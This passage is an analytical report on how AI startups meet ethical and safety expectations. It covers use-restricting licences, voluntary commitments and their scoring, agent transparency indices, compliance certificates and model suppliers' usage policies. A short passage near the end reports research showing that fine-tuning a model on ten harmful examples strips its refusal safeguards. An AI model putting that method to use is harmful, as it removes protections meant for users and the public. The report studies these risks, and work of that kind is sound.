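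The charter sets no penalty for breaking it. The group acknowledges there that it could not predict every use of its work, and refers readers to BLOOM's licence and model card, a document that describes what a model is for and where it fails. In *Stronger Together*, Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues (2023), all at Hugging Face, argue that charters, licences and technical documents depend on one another. On its own, a charter is often too vague to act on, and a company can go "ethics shopping" for whichever principles suit it.

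### How a use restriction reaches later users

The idea of putting ethical rules into licences is older than BigScience. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) proposed licences with legally enforceable conditions on how people use AI software. Ordinary open-source licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, allow any use, while a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) bans some uses. The OpenRAIL version allows all others, including commercial ones. After writing a licence for BLOOM, BigScience (2022) adapted it into a general one, dated 18 August, that anyone could attach to a model. Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, came out that month under a closely related licence dated 22 August.

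That licence, *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), bans 11 kinds of use, including breaking the law, exploiting minors, harassing people and giving medical advice. If a startup adapts Stable Diffusion to make product photos and sells the service to online shops, it can charge what it likes and add its own terms, but it must include the same bans in its contract with the shops and give them a copy of the licence. The same applies if it trains a new model to imitate Stable Diffusion. In theory, the bans therefore apply even to users who have no contact with the original developers.

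Some of the bans are broad. The ban on medical advice has no exception for products that doctors supervise, so it would exclude even a careful health startup. But a startup could follow the licence without testing its product or disclosing that its images are machine-made. BLOOM's licence did require people to disclose that text was machine-generated. A reader objected to this requirement in yjernite's *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a public thread where the project invited criticism.

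Only the copyright owner, or someone the owner has authorised, can enforce Stable Diffusion's licence directly. The copyright notice lists the researchers Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and unnamed contributors, but not Stability AI. A woman whose face appears in a fake nude image isn't a party to the licence and would have to rely on other laws. The photo startup could enforce its own contract with the shops, but it would be acting against its paying customers.

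The licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but this can't be done to a copy on an offline laptop. The copyright permission is irrevocable, and no clause ends it when a user breaks the rules. A licensor could still argue that the permission never covered banned uses. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training).

No court had tested behavioral use clauses as of May 2025, according to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025). The paper also describes tools for detecting violations as "severely lacking". To enforce a clause, a small developer would have to hear about the misuse, find out who was responsible and pay for a lawyer.

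### Developers often drop the restrictions

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced popular models into more than 136,000 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. By their count, 35.5% of the links between a model and a project broke the model's licence. Of the projects built on models with AI-specific licences, which usually restrict use, only 0.4% kept a licence of that kind, and nearly all used a permissive one.

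These figures count missing licence paperwork, so they include a programmer who makes a harmless photo app and forgets to copy the licence, but not one who copies it and then harasses people. Some projects may also contain only code that downloads the model from Hugging Face, where the original licence is still displayed. The result depends heavily on the method. A European Commission tool that doesn't account for AI licences found conflicts in 3.2% of the links. Still, the system relies on every developer passing the terms on, because later users may never see them if one developer leaves them out.

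People who adapt one model into another also usually keep the original's licence. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that about 85% of adapted models did so. When the licence changed, it usually became more permissive, sometimes in violation of the original terms.

For their paper *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported 60 licence conflicts to developers. Developers confirmed 11 and had fixed eight when the paper was written. Some of the confirmed cases involved OpenRAIL++, a later relative of Stable Diffusion's licence. Reporting a conflict can therefore get some developers to correct a licence, though none of these reports was about a harmful use.

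### Fewer new models restrict use

RAIL licences spread quickly after August 2022, but their share of licensed models on Hugging Face later fell.

| Date | Models with a RAIL licence | Share of models that have any licence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24% |
| May 2025 | about 79,000 | 12% |

The first three rows are from *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024). The last row is from their 2025 paper, which gives a share of 12.1%. The number of models is an estimate that assumes this is a share of the nearly 650,000 models with a licence. The 2025 paper describes adoption as increasing, which is true of the number of models but not of their share. The two papers may also have grouped licences differently.

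RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* scanned about 2.9 million models in May 2026 and found that OpenRAIL was still the third most common family of licences, after Apache and MIT. Nearly 70% of the models had no licence. Downloads are a better guide to what people use, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that the share going to models with acceptable-use terms like OpenRAIL's fell from 14.5% in 2023 to 9.7% in 2025.

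Some major developers have dropped their restrictions on how their models may be used. DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released the next one, R1, under the MIT licence. Google prohibited certain uses of its earlier Gemma models, but *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) lists Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. McDuff and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen models as having no use restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months. Google's models had 418 million downloads in 2026, and Meta's had 227 million.

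None of these developers is a typical startup, but their choices affect startups that build on their models. A founder who picks Qwen has no ethical terms to follow or pass on. The developers' reasons for changing course are unclear. McDuff and colleagues point to uncertainty about clauses that no court has tested, and developers may also have wanted to attract businesses that prefer simple terms.

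*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a compromise in which the developers released the Swiss model under Apache 2.0 but require people who download it from Hugging Face to agree to an acceptable-use policy first. This creates a record of who agreed, but it doesn't bind everyone who gets the model, because Apache 2.0 lets those who download it share copies with people who haven't agreed to the policy.

### Stable Diffusion and the LAION images

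Stability AI counts as early-stage in this report because it released Stable Diffusion two months before raising its $101 million seed round. The model's licence placed few limits on the company. It restricted what users did with the model and explicitly excluded the training data. Much of that data came from LAION-5B, an index of links to billions of captioned online images. LAION, a nonprofit that relies on volunteers, had compiled the index and put it online for anyone to use.

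In December 2023, 16 months after Stable Diffusion's release, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that LAION-5B included hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported 3,226 suspected cases, 1,008 of which outside experts had confirmed. Stable Diffusion's licence had banned users from exploiting minors, but nobody had made sure that its training data was free of such images.

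LAION took the dataset offline just before the report came out, and 404 Media reported the next year that a cleaned version was back. Withdrawing its best-known work for months was a sacrifice, although LAION had no sales to lose. Cleaning the data may not be enough to make a model safe. Fortune (2023) explained that researchers had previously thought image generators produced abuse imagery by combining adult pornography with ordinary photos of children. A model trained on both could still do that.

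Stability AI filtered explicit images more strictly when it trained later versions of Stable Diffusion. Many users disliked the results and stayed with the less safe version 1.5. This is a problem for the market view, because the people choosing the model weren't the ones it might harm.

David Thiel, who led the Stanford investigation, called for models based on version 1.5 to be withdrawn if they lacked safeguards. Runway, the startup that had published that version, removed its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other people uploaded their own copies. Longpre and colleagues found that two copies of version 1.5 were the second and fifth most downloaded models among those uploaded to the site over the following year, together accounting for 3.5% of the downloads.

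Stanford's researchers could find the images only because LAION had published its index, but publishing it also gave links to abuse images to everyone who downloaded it. The researchers could not have run the same check on a company's private dataset. This kind of inspection is becoming harder, since the share of downloads going to models with publicly available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to about 40% in 2025.

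### EleutherAI and Hugging Face

EleutherAI, a volunteer group formed in 2020 to build an open alternative to OpenAI's GPT-3, released its main language models without use restrictions. Its members argued that safety researchers outside the big companies needed large models to study, and that well-funded groups with bad intentions could build their own anyway. The second argument is weaker for small-scale misuse, because a scammer with a few hundred dollars can run a free model but can't afford to train one.

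In 2025, EleutherAI researchers and the UK AI Security Institute removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data, and found that it was then hard to teach the model that material through further training. Every copy of the model has this protection, whether or not its user has read the licence. The protection is less useful against someone who can find the missing information elsewhere and paste it into a prompt.

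Hugging Face has more direct power than a volunteer group because it hosts the files. With a reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models (Hugging Face, 2026), it is no longer an early-stage startup. Developers can require people to accept conditions before downloading a model from its site, and Longpre and colleagues found that models with such requirements made up about 3.6% of downloads in 2025. Hugging Face can also remove a model's page, but it can't delete the copies people already have.

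Its staff have also promoted model cards, and Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of models on the site had one. But an adapted model's card was about half as long as the original's, and roughly 30% of adapted models had cards labeled as automatically generated. Automation makes it easy for a small company to publish a card without anyone there thinking about the model's risks.

### Free tools for founders

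Small companies often lack the resources to write such documents from scratch. One entrepreneur told McDuff and colleagues that licensing was "not our expertise" and would have taken resources the team didn't have. In March 2024 the researchers put a free licence generator online, with 10 compulsory bans and 15 optional ones. People used it to create 308 licences in 14 months, which is few compared with the tens of thousands of models that reuse an existing RAIL licence.

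The Startups and Society Initiative began with founders who could find few practical tools for building a company responsibly. They wrote their own, including a guide based on more than 100 interviews, and gave them away. The group says leaders at Stanford, IBM, Disney and Y Combinator have used the guide. Most of the users it names are universities, investors and large organisations, so it is hard to tell whether the guide changed what any startup did.

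When the group merged into Responsible Innovation Labs, which offers startups coaching, its founders said they would turn to other parts of the field. Hugging Face is still very active and EleutherAI was publishing research in 2025, but it is unclear how active LAION is now. BigScience ended after it released BLOOM, though its licences are still in use. A startup with a question about one of these licences may have trouble finding anyone with the authority to answer it.

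## Whether voluntary commitments reach companies below the frontier

A licence like Stable Diffusion's applies to a startup only if it builds on a model that carries one. Since 2023, governments have also asked AI companies directly for public promises about safety. Fewer than 50 companies have signed the main sets of promises, and most of them are large or train some of the most capable models. The few startups below the frontier that signed have published little evidence that they are carrying out the more expensive promises.

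### Who signed

The White House obtained its first voluntary commitments in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), eight more companies signed that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024.

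Companies promised to share information about risks, guard their models' weights against theft, reward people who reported faults, and have both employees and outsiders try to make the models misbehave. They also promised to mark AI-made audio and images, publish what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change. These eight promises were meant to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

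At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a second set of promises, mainly to adopt a framework for managing severe risks. Several did so by writing a policy that sets out what they will do if a model reaches certain capabilities. Nine of the 16 had already signed the White House commitments. Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments later, including Magic, a startup that trains models to write code.

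| Commitments | Date | Signatories | Startups below the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, first round | July 2023 | 7 | Inflection |
| White House, second round | September 2023 | 8 | Cohere, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| White House, third round | July 2024 | 1 | None |
| Seoul summit | May 2024 | 16 at first | Cohere, Inflection, Mistral AI, Zhipu |
| EU code of practice | From August 2025 | 29 in February 2026, later 22 | Several, including Black Forest Labs, Bria AI and Pleias |
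| White House accord | September 2026 | 6 | None |

Most of the startups in the first four rows were smaller than Google but large for startups. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion a few weeks before it signed, and Cohere and Scale AI were past Series B. Stability AI was arguably the closest to early-stage, since it signed 11 months after its seed round, but that round was about 20 times the size of an ordinary one.

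Nobody seems to have an up-to-date count of AI startups. Bessen and colleagues found 3,790 to contact for their survey in early 2021, and there are probably many more now. The four startups that signed the White House commitments would be about 0.1% of the 2021 count. Counting every company that signed any of these commitments as a startup would raise the share to at most 1.3%.

So few startups appear on these lists that one can infer almost nothing from them about how an ordinary startup behaves. The missing startups didn't necessarily refuse to sign. The White House sought promises from leading companies, and a startup that rents its model would have had little to promise about protecting model weights.

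### Which models the White House promises covered

The July 2023 voluntary commitments applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text's examples of that frontier included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. In September the White House changed the comparison to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

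Suppose GPT-4 scores 100 on some scale of capability, and a startup whose best model scores 40 trains a new one that scores 55. Under the July wording, the startup has no duties until it builds a model that beats GPT-4. Under the September wording, the new model is covered because it beats the startup's previous best. The change mattered mainly to companies behind the frontier. The two versions had roughly the same effect on OpenAI, since its own best model was at the frontier.

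It gave those companies real duties on paper, but a more capable model could be exempt. A startup that went from 5 to 6 on the same scale would have to test the new model for its ability to help with biological weapons or copy itself. A competitor that already had a model at 40 and released a second one at 39 would have no duties for the new one, even if millions of people used it. This is backwards if duties should follow capability, but one argument for it is that a small company would get some practice at testing before its models became dangerous.

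The September wording also leaves some common cases unclear. A startup releasing its first model has no earlier one to compare it with. If a company fine-tunes someone else's model, it is debatable whether the company "produced" the result, and a similar argument arose over SB 1047. A startup that only rents a model produces none and would have no duties under either version. Inflection's position is uncertain too, because it signed under the July wording and none of its models was among the examples of the frontier. If the July text still applied to it, Inflection could have kept its promise without doing anything, as long as the models it released were weaker than GPT-4.

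### What four startups had published by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues checked whether the signatories had kept their promises by breaking the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, worded as in the original text. They searched the 16 companies' own public documents up to 31 December 2024 and gave a company a point for each indicator with enough evidence. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

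The four startups all scored below the 53% average.

| Commitment | Indicators | Cohere | Inflection | Scale AI | Stability AI | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 35% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17% or 23% |
| Rewards for reporting faults | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 34% |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 92% |
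| Public reporting | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 55% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 35% |
| Total | 30 | 13 (43%) | 11 (37%) | 12 (40%) | 11 (37%) | 53% |

Wang and colleagues give two averages for protecting weights because they score Palantir inconsistently. The average is 17% in their abstract, where Palantir is among 11 companies with no points, and 23% in their detailed results, where it has all three. Their exact overall average of 53.3% includes Palantir's three points and would be 52.7% without them. They also give Scale AI's total as both 36.7% and 40%, and the detailed results support 40%. Neither discrepancy affects the startups' scores for protecting weights, which are all zero.

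Even these totals somewhat overstate how well the startups did. A company that made no audio or image models got full credit for marking such content, which seems to be how Cohere, Inflection and Scale AI earned four points each. Without the four indicators on marking, Cohere's score would fall from 43% to 35% and Inflection's from 37% to 27%. All 16 companies also got a point for belonging to a forum that shares information, because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

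All four startups had published what their models could do, as had every other company. Wang and colleagues point out that this helps companies sell their models. None of the four had published safety evaluation results or shown that its own staff did red teaming, though three had shown that outsiders did some. Supporters of the law view would expect roughly this pattern, with more evidence that companies kept promises that also help with marketing than promises that take staff time and may produce embarrassing results.

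The startups' small size doesn't explain their low scores very well. Adobe, Apple, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir and Salesforce are large companies that were also outside the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of the most advanced models. They averaged 42%, hardly more than the startups' 39%. The Forum's six members averaged 74%, and one of them, Anthropic, scored 80% though it was less than four years old at the end of 2024.

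Companies that train frontier models may have taken the commitments more seriously because the risks they cover, such as help with weapons, mostly apply to models like theirs. The Forum also publishes technical reports that help its members carry out such commitments. Part of the gap comes from the scoring itself, though, because Wang and colleagues based most of the points for sharing information about risks on Forum membership.

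The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the search ended, so Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap. They think the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the scores partly reflect which companies the White House approached first.

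### Why a zero doesn't prove that a company did nothing

A zero in this scoring means that Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence from the company itself. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, included a promise to publish anything. A startup could have tested its model thoroughly, kept the results private and scored zero for red teaming while still keeping its commitment.

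Companies have good reasons to keep some of this secret. For example, a detailed account of how a company protects its weights would help a thief. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each got two of the three points for weights, so a company can evidently say something useful without revealing too much. Those three also have far more people to write these descriptions. At a small company, an engineer who restricts access to the weights in an afternoon may see no reason to spend another day describing this on the website.

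Some of the promises also didn't suit the companies that made them. Scale AI, for example, mainly prepared data for other companies' models. Wang and colleagues think it makes little sense to ask companies that mostly don't develop models to strengthen their protection of model weights, and recommend different commitments for different parts of the supply chain. The White House did something like this in 2024, when it obtained separate promises from model developers and data providers about sexual images made or shared without consent.

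The timing of the search for evidence put Inflection at a disadvantage, because Microsoft had hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024, nine months before the search ended. Inflection continued as a company, but most of the people who had made the promises were gone. A startup can take only a week to lose nearly everyone who knows what it agreed to, which rarely happens at a large company.

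A point can also mislead, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company did other things that worked against it. Stability AI's only point for research on risks to society was for protecting children. A year before the search ended, Stanford researchers had reported child abuse images in LAION-5B, one of Stable Diffusion's sources of training data. A company can take steps against such images after training a model on them.

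Small differences between the startups' scores mean very little. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so Cohere and Stability AI are only two indicators apart. Two people scored each company independently, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 decisions before the whole team settled them, often because the commitments were vague. "Protect children", for instance, could mean blocking abuse images or limiting how young children use a chatbot.

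None of this shows whether signing changed what a startup did. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, and scored each one once. If Cohere would have arranged outside red teaming anyway, the point it received for doing so doesn't show that the commitments had an effect. A better test would compare Cohere with a similar company that never signed, using documents from before and after 2023.

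### The EU code

Far more small companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models than signed in Washington or Seoul. The code is voluntary, but it is tied to the AI Act, a law companies must follow whether or not they sign. About 26 companies were among the first to sign, just before the Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025).

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes it easier to comply with the AI Act, which is valuable to a startup with no lawyer on staff. A company that signs can show that it meets its legal duties by following the code. Companies that don't sign have to show this another way and, according to the European Commission, face more paperwork and less certainty. The code also includes a form for documenting a model, so a small developer doesn't have to design its own.

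The code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, while the one on safety and security applies only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. An ordinary small signatory has therefore agreed to describe its model and respect copyright, but not to run the code's tests for severe harm. Supporters of the proportion view want this arrangement. Counting signatures greatly overstates how far safety testing has spread.

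The list of small signatories has also become shorter. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), an issue of an EU compliance newsletter, put the number of signatories at 29 on 3 February 2026. This matches one version of the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), with 28 companies plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. A later version had 21 companies plus xAI. Eight little-known companies, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, were no longer listed, but all the large companies still were, and AI Studio Delta had been added.

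The Commission doesn't explain the change on its page. The eight companies may have withdrawn or closed, or the Commission may have decided that they didn't provide general-purpose models and had no reason to sign. If they were removed for that reason, the original list overstated the code's reach among small model developers. If they left because compliance was too much work, that would support the law view's prediction about what happens when promises become hard to keep.

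Those that remained include some companies of modest size that do develop models. Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and its founders include Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, the two researchers named in Stable Diffusion's copyright notice. Bria AI also makes image models, while Pleias trains language models. All three would have duties under the Act if they offered their models in the EU, so they may have signed more because of the law than from any wish to go beyond it.

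### The September 2026 accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All six had signed at least one of the earlier sets of promises. No small company signed, and the text is about companies that train and deploy frontier models.

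The accord has four layers. A company first monitors its models during training and use, for example to make sure they don't break into computer systems. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. Finally, an independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure someone fixes the problems they find.

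These promises are more specific than those of 2023 and have dates. According to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for the directors' committee to meet by then. Outsiders will be able to see fairly easily whether a company has hired an auditor, but they may not learn what the auditor found, because the reports go to the directors.

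The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it mentions that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

Four layers would be hard to fit into a ten-person startup. If one employee ran the controls and another checked them, a fifth of the staff would be doing this work before the company had paid an auditor or found independent directors. Nobody has proposed that startups do this. But the six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, and later laws might be based on these. Small companies would then have to follow rules written by much larger competitors, the kind of outcome a16z and Y Combinator have warned about.

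### What the makers of AI agents disclose

What companies publish about their products can also show how far safety practices have spread, whether or not those companies have signed any commitments. Two surveys have examined this information for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as searching websites and filling in forms, with little supervision. Many startups sell agents that run on a rented model.

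The first survey, *The AI Agent Index*, by Casper and colleagues, came out in early 2025 and covered 67 agents. About a fifth had a public safety policy, and fewer than a tenth had reported safety tests by outsiders. The second edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, covers only 30 agents but in more detail, with 45 facts about each drawn from public information available by the end of 2025.

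The 2025 AI Agent Index found a system card written specifically for the agent for only four of the 30 agents it covered, all from frontier companies: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. It found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Companies were much more willing to describe their products' features than their safety testing.

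The two editions differ too much to show a trend. The first had broader entry rules and included agents built by academic research groups. The second has many new questions and, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, kept only nine unchanged from the first. These changes alone could explain a rise or fall in the share of agents with safety tests.

The 2025 edition also offers very little evidence about early-stage startups. It included an agent only if its developer was worth at least $1 billion, its developer was prominent in the field (for example, by having signed the Seoul commitments), or the agent itself was popular, with at least 10,000 searches or, for open-source projects, 20,000 stars on GitHub. It excluded specialised products, such as agents for lawyers, regardless of popularity. Staufer and colleagues warn that smaller agents may show different patterns.

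A small company could still be included if it was popular. Browser Use, which raised a $17 million seed round in 2025, makes an agent that operates websites for its users. Once users give the agent a task, they can't intervene until it finishes. The company advertises that the agent can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". This case shows that a startup can reach a large audience with a highly autonomous product long before it has as many staff as OpenAI, though one case doesn't establish what seed-stage companies usually do.

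Most of the agents in the index run on OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's models, but much of an agent's risk comes from what the startup adds to the model. A model that writes a bad refund policy does little damage by itself, but it could send out the refunds if it were connected to a shop's payment system. The supplier's system card doesn't cover these additions, though a startup might reasonably think that the supplier has already done the safety testing and point customers to the card. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model may falsely reassure buyers.

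The companies do publish some things that business customers ask for. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer documented that it met a compliance standard, such as SOC 2, which covers how a company protects its customers' data. Developers referred to an AI safety framework for only half of the agents. This partly supports the market view, since companies seem to provide the evidence that helps them win contracts, but a data security certificate doesn't measure how often an agent does something harmful.

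As with the White House scores, missing information doesn't prove that nobody did the work. Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A company with good test results could easily have reported them then, so missing information is slightly stronger evidence that the work wasn't done than it is in Wang and colleagues' study, which relied entirely on published documents.

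### Smaller developers in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average in the 2025 edition was 41. Two of the smaller developers, Writer and AI21 Labs, scored 72 and 66, well above OpenAI's 35. Two others, Mistral AI and the image company Midjourney, scored 18 and 14. IBM came first with 95.

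Writer, AI21 Labs and IBM sell mainly to businesses, which often want documents before they buy. Midjourney sells mostly to individuals, who rarely ask for any. The market view explains those four scores well, but it explains Mistral's score less well, because Mistral also sells to businesses. The founder view predicts large differences between similar companies, but not which ones will be open.

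Signing commitments doesn't explain the scores either. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code, while AI21 Labs signed neither and took no part in the White House commitments, yet AI21 disclosed far more about how it built its models. The index measures transparency rather than safety, so a company could score well by publishing a thorough account of a badly tested model.

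## Customers, model suppliers, insurers and the law

Customers may have some power over how a small AI company behaves, since the companies that scored highest in the transparency index sell mainly to businesses. A startup's model supplier, its insurer and the state can also stop a sale or a product. A startup that sells to businesses usually has to satisfy the customer first, and most of the customer's questions are about protecting data.

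### What a business customer checks

When a startup sells scan-reading software to a hospital, the hospital's procurement staff often start with a security questionnaire. It covers how the startup encrypts data, who can open patients' records and what happens after a breach. The staff also ask for an outside report or certificate, and lawyers then negotiate the contract. This differs from the market view, in which a hospital won't buy the software unless the startup can prove that it works.

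In the United States, the usual report is called SOC 2. The startup hires an accounting firm to examine evidence of its security measures, such as records of who can log in to its servers, and give an opinion on them. Every SOC 2 audit covers security, and the startup can add other subjects, such as privacy or whether its systems process data accurately. But the framework sets no limit on how often an AI model may be wrong, so a startup with an inaccurate tumour detector could pass if it kept the scans safe.

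Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* explains that ISO 42001, an international AI standard from 2023, covers how a company manages AI rather than how an AI agent behaves. An auditor checks, for example, that someone is responsible for assessing risks and that the company acts on what it finds. The company largely sets its own targets, so a certified startup may have set them too low.

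The hospital can ask for more in the contract, such as a minimum accuracy, notice before the startup changes its model, or the right to run its own tests. Two startup lawyers warn in Bloomberg Government's *Growth-Stage Companies Need AI Compliance Framework That Scales* (2026) that the usual terms for online software may not fully cover AI risks. They also say that customers now expect startups to show that they manage AI responsibly, and not to put this off until the next funding round. The lawyers sell this kind of advice, and they give no figures for how many customers ask startups to show this.

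Software contracts also commonly cap the seller's liability at about a year's fees. If the hospital pays $60,000 a year and a missed tumour costs it $1 million, it may recover only $60,000. The hospital would learn more from testing the software on its own scans before signing than from either document, though a small clinic may not have anyone who can run the test.

### Delve and hollow certificates

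Buyers often stop vetting a supplier once they have its SOC 2 report, according to Chio, whose company, Coverbase, sells software for vetting suppliers. They had a reason to check further after March 2026, when an anonymous blogger accused Delve, a startup that helps companies prepare for audits, of faking its customers' compliance (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). Delve was itself an early-stage startup, about three years old, and had raised a $32 million Series A round in July 2025.

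deepdelver worked for one of Delve's customers and compared notes with people at others. By this account, Delve's platform supplied minutes of board meetings that had never happened, along with three ready-made security incidents and ten standard risks, and a customer could accept them all with a few clicks. A public page listing the customer's security measures was ready before anyone had done any work. deepdelver also alleges that Delve drafted the auditors' conclusions and that audit firms approved them without proper checks.

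Delve denied this in *Response to Misleading Claims*, maintaining that independent, licensed auditors tested customers' security and issued the reports. It described the minutes and policies as templates that customers were responsible for correcting. In a second reply, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik admitted that the company "fell short" of its own standard as it grew. He said it was dropping some audit firms, offering customers free new audits and halting any automation that touched the audits. He still called many of the claims fabricated or misleading, and alleged that an attacker had stolen the data behind them.

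The two sides agree that Delve supplied prewritten board minutes, but they disagree about what customers were supposed to do with them. Delve's first reply called its auditors established firms. Its second said it was removing some that didn't meet its standards, which weakens the first reply but isn't an admission of fraud. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* describes later security failures at two Delve customers, LiteLLM and Context AI, and reports that Y Combinator, an early backer, cut ties with Delve. The failures don't prove that the two customers' audits were worthless, since hackers also break into companies whose audits were honest.

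deepdelver's account is most revealing about the customer, deepdelver's own company. It adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them, and its misleading security page helped it close deals. People rarely invent admissions like these, even anonymously. The admissions fit the law view's prediction that startups will take the steps buyers can see and skip the slower work behind them.

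The price should also have made customers suspicious. deepdelver reports that Delve first asked for $15,000 for a SOC 2 report, then offered it for $6,000 together with a second security certificate and a 200-hour penetration test, in which testers try to break in. Spending the whole $6,000 on the penetration test would have paid for it at only $30 an hour and left nothing for the audits. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability for a flawed certificate may fall on the companies that relied on it, which could include a startup that accepted such an offer.

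### What a startup inherits from its model supplier

A startup that rents its model can operate only while its supplier allows it. Most of the agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so those companies' rules apply to many products whose makers have signed no safety commitments.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a usage policy, which a startup accepts when it opens an account. The policies ban uses such as making weapons and restrict some products that a startup might reasonably want to sell. At the end of 2025, OpenAI prohibited tailored medical or legal advice unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. Anthropic required that a qualified person review such advice before it reached a consumer, and that the consumer know AI had helped produce it. Google's Gemini API terms ruled out clinical use and medical advice. A health chatbot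 that complied with one supplier's terms could therefore break another's.

A startup also benefits from its model supplier's safety work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all train their models to refuse many dangerous requests. Anthropic runs extra filters on its most capable models to block help with biological and other weapons. OpenAI offers developers a free, optional tool that flags harmful text and images. Google lets developers tighten or turn off filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, but they can't change its protections against child abuse material.

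The startup still has to test whatever it adds to the model with its own users in mind. A general safety test may not show whether a tutoring app is still suitable for a nine-year-old after an hour of conversation. When the supplier replaces the model with a new version, the startup needs to repeat its tests.

Fine-tuning a model can remove some of its supplier's safeguards. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. The model then complied with nearly all kinds of harmful request. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened its safeguards, though much less. A startup that fine-tunes a model therefore can't rely on safety tests the supplier ran beforehand.

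### When a supplier cuts off a startup

Suppliers can suspend customers who break their rules, which is a severe penalty for a company with one product. In 2021 OpenAI ended access for Project December, a chatbot site run by the independent developer Jason Rohrer, after he refused to add the filters and monitoring OpenAI wanted. In January 2024 it suspended Delphi, a startup that had built a chatbot imitating the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips. OpenAI's rules barred political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent.

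In November 2025 OpenAI suspended the small toymaker FoloToy after testers from the consumer group PIRG found that FoloToy's AI teddy bear would discuss sex and explain where to find knives. FoloToy stopped selling the bear, then resumed sales about a week later after what it called a safety review. None of the investors, ethics boards or voluntary commitments described so far has so clearly got a small company to withdraw a product this quickly.

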